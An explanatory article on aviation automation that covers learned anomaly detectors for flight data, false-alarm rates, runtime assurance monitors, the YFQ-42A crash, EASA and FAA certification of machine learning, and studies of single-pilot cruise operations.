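Today's autopilots check for conflicts that a designer foresaw, while a learned anomaly detector does not need a list of such conflicts. Engineers train it on records of ordinary flights, and it then scores new flight data by how far they depart from the usual pattern. If the score passes a threshold, the detector raises an alert.

### How a detector scores a flight

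One common design is the autoencoder, a neural network that compresses flight data into a smaller set of numbers and then rebuilds the original data from them. Training adjusts the network until it rebuilds ordinary flights accurately. Because the compressed set is so small, the network has to rely on how readings usually go together, such as speed, flaps and engine power on an approach. It rebuilds data poorly when they break these patterns, and the size of the error serves as the score for how unusual the data are.

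Suppose an airliner is at 700 feet on an approach with landing flaps extended and its engines at idle (the figures are invented):

| Reading | Measured | Rebuilt by the network | Error | Usual error | Error compared with usual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airspeed | 140 knots | 144 knots | 4 knots | 4 knots | 1 time |
| Pitch | 6° | 3° | 3° | 1° | 3 times |
| Engine power | 30% | 55% | 25 points | 5 points | 5 times |

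The average is 3, compared with about 1 on an ordinary approach, so a threshold of 2 would produce an alert. Each reading would pass a limit check, because idle power and a pitch of 6 degrees are each common at other points in a flight, but the combination is unusual.

*Pneuma* (2026), a set of test problems built from commercial aircraft data, uses this kind of score to look for developing maintenance faults. Flights that seem ordinary may already involve a fault in its early stages, so *Pneuma* treats the last 100 flights before a fault as possible warnings and leaves out the 400 before those to keep early faults from becoming part of the normal pattern.

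Other researchers have tried this method on recorded airliner landings. *Improving Variational Autoencoder using Random Fourier Transformation* (2026) uses 16,000 flights from a set of 99,000, with ten readings per flight over 160 seconds as the aircraft descended through 1,000 feet. Experts had identified approaches on which the flaps came out late, but the network trained without those labels.

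Those recorders stored each reading about once a second, which gives 1,600 values per flight. If the score is a plain average, as in *Pneuma*, an error ten times the usual size that lasts one second in a single reading raises the score only from 1 to 1.006. Such a detector could easily miss spikes as brief as those that pitched the Qantas A330 down in 2008. Scoring shorter stretches would help, but it would also create more chances for false alarms.

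Detection rates are easier to find for drones. *HEP Statistical Inference for UAV Fault Detection* (2026) tests a detector for damaged propeller blades on recorded data. The false-alarm rate was 20.4 per cent when the detector was set to catch 80 per cent of the damage, 46 per cent when set to catch 90 per cent, and 69.4 per cent when set to catch 95 per cent.

A separate result in the same paper looks much better. With the threshold set so that 5 per cent of scores from healthy drones exceeded it, the detector caught 93 per cent of cases with 10 per cent blade damage and 81.2 per cent of those with 5 per cent damage. The two sets of figures are hard to reconcile, so neither is a reliable guide to how well the detector would work on a new drone. The researchers also had to refit their models for a different type of drone, and an airline would probably have to do the same for each aircraft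 type.

*Runtime Anomaly Detection for Drones* (2025) combines learned models with fixed rules, which together caught 93.84 per cent of anomalies on average. The learned models alone had a false-alarm rate of only 0.58 per cent, but they missed most cases of one wind problem and one sensor problem. In the missed cases the researchers examined, the drone's data closely resembled data from a normal mission.

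An airliner's autopilot can cause the same difficulty by masking the effects of ice or uneven thrust. A detector would also need to read the control wheel's position and have learned how far the wheel normally moves.

A high score also means only that the data are unfamiliar. Go-arounds are rare but usually safe, and a descent with the wrong altimeter setting can look ordinary. On Turkish Airlines 1951, a detector would probably not have flagged the idle thrust while it still suited the crew's plan.

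### Why most alerts could be false

None of these detectors was alerting airline crews in flight. If one were, its usefulness would depend heavily on how rare emergencies are.

Suppose a detector catches 99 per cent of emergencies and raises a false alarm on 0.5 per cent of ordinary flights, and that one flight in 10,000 has an emergency of the kind it can detect. All three figures are invented, and the first two are better than any of the drone results. In a million flights, the detector would catch 99 of the 100 emergencies and raise about 5,000 false alarms, so only about one alert in 50 would be real.

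The same detector does better or worse as emergencies become more or less common:

| How common emergencies are | Real alerts per million flights | False alerts per million flights | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 flight in 100 | 9,900 | 4,950 | 67% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 990 | 4,995 | 17% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99 | 5,000 | 2% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 5,000 | 0.2% |

If one flight in 10,000 has an emergency, the false-alarm rate would have to fall about fiftyfold, to roughly one in 10,000 ordinary flights, for half the alerts to be real. Engineers would struggle to measure a rate that low, because 100,000 recorded flights would contain only about ten false alarms.

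The example counts one decision per flight, but a detector meant to help the crew has to score the flight continuously. A two-hour flight contains 45 stretches of 160 seconds. If each has an independent 0.5 per cent chance of a false alarm, about one flight in five will have at least one. Requiring the score to stay high for some time before raising an alarm reduces false alarms, but it also delays real ones, just as the same requirement delays disconnection.

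The harm from false alarms depends on how the alerts are used. An analyst who reviews flights afterwards can dismiss 50 false alerts to find one real problem, although *Pneuma* warns that even in maintenance, too many alarms can make inspections too expensive. In the cockpit, crews would soon learn to ignore an alert that was wrong 98 per cent of the time, and software that acted on such alerts automatically could create more danger than it removed.

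The first row of the table suggests a better use for the detector. Once an autopilot has disconnected or a fault message has appeared, a real problem is much more likely, so the detector's alarms might be right more often than wrong. It could then help the crew work out which readings do not fit. However, its false-alarm rate would probably be higher too, because a fault or severe weather makes the data unlike those of an ordinary flight.

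### A simple monitor for a complex controller

With runtime assurance, software does not have to recognise every unusual situation. A complex controller, which may include learned software, flies the aircraft. A much simpler monitor checks whether the aircraft is nearing a boundary it must not cross, such as a minimum height or speed. If it is, the monitor switches control to a simple fallback controller. Engineers verify the monitor, the switch and the fallback thoroughly, so they do not have to prove that the complex controller is always right. Auto GCAS works on a similar principle, with the pilot in place of the complex controller.

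The monitor still needs a threshold for when to act. For example, an uncrewed aircraft might be flying at 50 metres per second straight towards airspace it must not enter. Its fallback is a turn at 30 degrees of bank, which has a radius of 50² ÷ (9.81 × tan 30°), or about 440 metres. Allowing two seconds to switch and start the turn adds 100 metres, and an allowance for position error adds 20. The monitor must therefore act about 560 metres from the boundary.

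With a tailwind of 15 metres per second, the aircraft drifts towards the boundary throughout the turn and needs more than 800 metres. Designers could use the larger distance every time, but the monitor would then interrupt many flights that were in no danger. If they use the smaller one, the fallback will sometimes start too late.

The fallback also has to keep the aeroplane flying safely, whereas a car can usually brake to a stop. If airspeed readings fail in level cruise, holding pitch and thrust works for a while, but doing so in a valley would be dangerous. Near the ground, a climb may be safer if the engines have enough power. No single fallback suits every phase of flight, so something has to select the right one, which adds back some of the complexity that the simple monitor was meant to avoid.

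The monitor also depends on its sensors, and false readings can make it act needlessly, as when frozen vanes triggered the A321's protection near Pamplona. If a monitor and the controller it checks use the same false GPS position, neither can correct the other.

An ordinary autopilot disconnection is structured much like runtime assurance. The computers check their data and limits, and the pilot is the fallback. Pilots are very capable, but they cannot be verified the way software can, and they may need several seconds to respond.

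### The YFQ-42A crash

An uncrewed aircraft has no pilot aboard to take over. On 6 April 2026, a YFQ-42A, an uncrewed fighter that General Atomics built for the US Air Force, crashed shortly after taking off from a company-owned airport in the California desert. Nobody was hurt, but the aircraft was a total loss. The company suspended flight tests and, in its *Statement on YFQ-42A Flight Incident* (2026), declined to speculate about the cause.

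Testing resumed on 21 May with changed software. General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) attributes the crash to the autopilot miscalculating the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash* reports that the Air Force and the company conducted the safety review together. According to Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* (2026), the company's president said the autopilot was a new, high-performance design for this prototype.

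Weight affects how much lift an aircraft needs, and the centre of gravity affects how strongly a control movement pitches it. An autopilot with the wrong values for these can therefore move the controls too far or not far enough, even if every sensor is working. A monitor might detect the resulting motion, but just after take-off there is very little height in which a fallback could recover the aircraft. It is unclear from the maker's explanation whether a monitor or a person on the ground could have saved this aircraft.

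### What regulators accept so far

Aviation software has assurance levels from A to E, according to how much harm a failure could do. Level A covers software whose failure could be catastrophic, and level C corresponds to a "major" failure, the rating Airbus gave to the loss of airspeed before Air France 447. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by the aircraft-industry engineers Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, explains that EASA will at first accept machine learning only below level B, and only models trained beforehand on labelled examples. EASA would therefore not at first accept a detector that learned from unlabelled flights, like the autoencoder.

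The usual methods of checking software do not work well on neural networks. Testers of conventional software measure how much of the program their tests run. In a neural network, every input activates all the neurons to some degree, so a single test can reach 100 per cent coverage and reveal almost nothing. Regulators therefore want evidence about the training data and about how the model performs on data not used in training. Emergencies are hard to cover this way because recorded flights contain few examples of them.

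EASA (2026), in a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, sorts software applications by the role of the human. At level 1 the software assists a person, at level 2 it can act under human oversight, and at level 3 it operates with little or no human intervention in real time. EASA stresses that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough alone. It also asks whether the role expected of that person is realistic in abnormal conditions, which matters when a pilot has to take over after the autopilot disconnects.

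EASA is still preparing its rules. In November 2025 it proposed specifications on trustworthy AI, which it presents as aviation's response to the EU's AI Act. In June 2026, EASA (2026) published draft guidance that extends to level 3 and to reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error. Comments closed in August. EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS)* (2026) schedules the first decisions for 2027.

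The FAA is instead working through individual applications. It agrees that existing methods are insufficient, and its machine-learning page, *Technical Discipline*, states that assurance for such systems "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance". The agency's 2024 roadmap separates "learned" software, which stays fixed after training, from software that keeps learning in service, and the first approvals will be for the fixed kind.

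One early case is a small neural network from Collins Aerospace, Cofer's employer, that recommends a cruising altitude. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA and Collins agreed on how the company could show compliance. The network is at level D, and the pilot decides whether to follow its advice. On 28 September 2026, the FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* listed no draft policies on aircraft certification.

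An international committee has been writing a joint standard, which it planned to publish in mid-2026. The first version covers only levels C and D because the members had not agreed on how to handle A and B. A learned detector that advises the crew therefore has a possible route to approval. One that could take control or switch off a flight-control protection would probably belong at a higher level and has no agreed route yet.

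### One pilot in cruise

Aircraft manufacturers have proposed that one pilot could fly alone during the cruise while the other sleeps. They argue that current cockpits already automate enough of the cruise for this, and that new procedures, training and aircraft systems would keep it as safe as having two pilots at the controls. Long-haul flights could then carry fewer pilots. A later step would be a single pilot for the whole flight.

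Airline pilots' organisations object strongly to reduced-crew operations. IFALPA, their international federation, accepts that automation can make a two-pilot crew safer but argues that it cannot replace one of them, citing workload, fatigue, security and the risk that the remaining pilot becomes incapacitated. In Mexico Business News' *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*, the president of the US pilots' union ALPA calls removing pilots from the flight deck "a dangerous idea". These groups have jobs to protect, but an independent study for EASA raised many of the same concerns.

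Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) combined literature reviews, interviews, a pilot survey and two simulator experiments in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*. In the concept they tested, one pilot is away from the cockpit for 150 minutes, including the time needed to wake up fully. Today, a pilot may take a "controlled rest" of at most 45 minutes in the seat, and then waits 20 minutes before taking control.

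In the simulator, pilots flying alone rated their workload as comfortable in normal conditions. Crews handled an engine fire equally well after an interrupted rest and in normal operations, but the resting pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire began. However, 80 per cent of crews reported high fatigue during the solo period, and several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep. One pilot flying alone chose an unsuitable diversion airport, and the crew corrected the mistake only after the other pilot returned.

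Rutten and colleagues could not find a replacement for several things a second pilot does. For example, they found no equipment that could match a pilot's ability to detect every kind of impairment in a colleague. In an older simulation, colleagues took 90 seconds on average to notice that a pilot had become subtly incapacitated, with times ranging from 30 seconds to four minutes. Software could cross-check some predictable tasks, but not every decision.

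The researchers concluded that nobody can currently demonstrate that one pilot in cruise is as safe as two. They did not go as far as calling it unsafe, partly because manufacturers had not given them details of some systems in development. The financial case is also unproven, since the researchers expected little economic benefit unless regulators changed the limits on flight duty time.

### Who would take over?

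If the autopilot disconnected during the solo period, the pilot in the cockpit would have to fly, diagnose the fault, talk to air traffic control and wake the other pilot. Grogginess after sleep, known as sleep inertia, can last up to 35 minutes. Pilots in the experiments found a fixed recovery period unrealistic in an emergency, especially if the captain was resting. A sleepy captain might therefore join in too early, or the pilot flying might have to manage alone for half an hour.

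A captain who returns to the cockpit quickly may still arrive too late. The captain of Air France 447 was back 97 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, when the aircraft was already deep in a stall.

The flight 447 accident also shows that a second pilot at the controls does not guarantee a recovery. The crews who coped with similar failures mostly just left the pitch unchanged, which one pilot can also do. But the pilot monitoring on flight 447 did point out the climb, and a pilot flying alone would have nobody to do that.

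The solo cruise therefore depends on the autopilot staying engaged. Rutten and colleagues say it requires an autopilot that still works after a system failure, and pilots in the experiments needed the autopilot to finish recovering from a complex failure alone. The upgrades that keep an autopilot engaged with less data make the solo cruise more feasible, but they cannot cover every combination of failures.

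A single event could also affect both pilots and the aircraft. If the cabin lost pressure at 35,000 feet, a person without oxygen would typically have 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness. The resting pilot would have to wake up, understand the problem and put on a mask in that time. The researchers assumed that an aircraft approved for solo cruise would begin an emergency descent automatically, which again requires working automation.

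If one pilot flew the whole flight alone, there would be no resting colleague to wake for help. *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs* (Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025) examines this kind of operation separately. Help could come from the ground or from an automatic landing system. A person on the ground would need a reliable data link and enough information to understand the aircraft's state within seconds. An automatic system would need to meet a higher standard than Garmin's Autoland did.

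A learned anomaly detector may be a poor substitute for the second pilot's cross-check, because a lone pilot is badly placed to sort one real alert from 50 false ones and may have no colleague awake to ask. Rutten and colleagues judge that the hardest failures to detect are those that produce wrong but plausible data without warning, such as a false position from GPS spoofing, in which someone broadcasts counterfeit satellite signals.

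EASA has decided that new cockpit technology must first be shown to improve safety in normal flights with two pilots. That would also be a sensible way to test a detector, because there would still be two pilots on board and both could judge its alerts. EASA intended to write rules for such "smart cockpits", but its 2026 safety plan lists that work as on hold.
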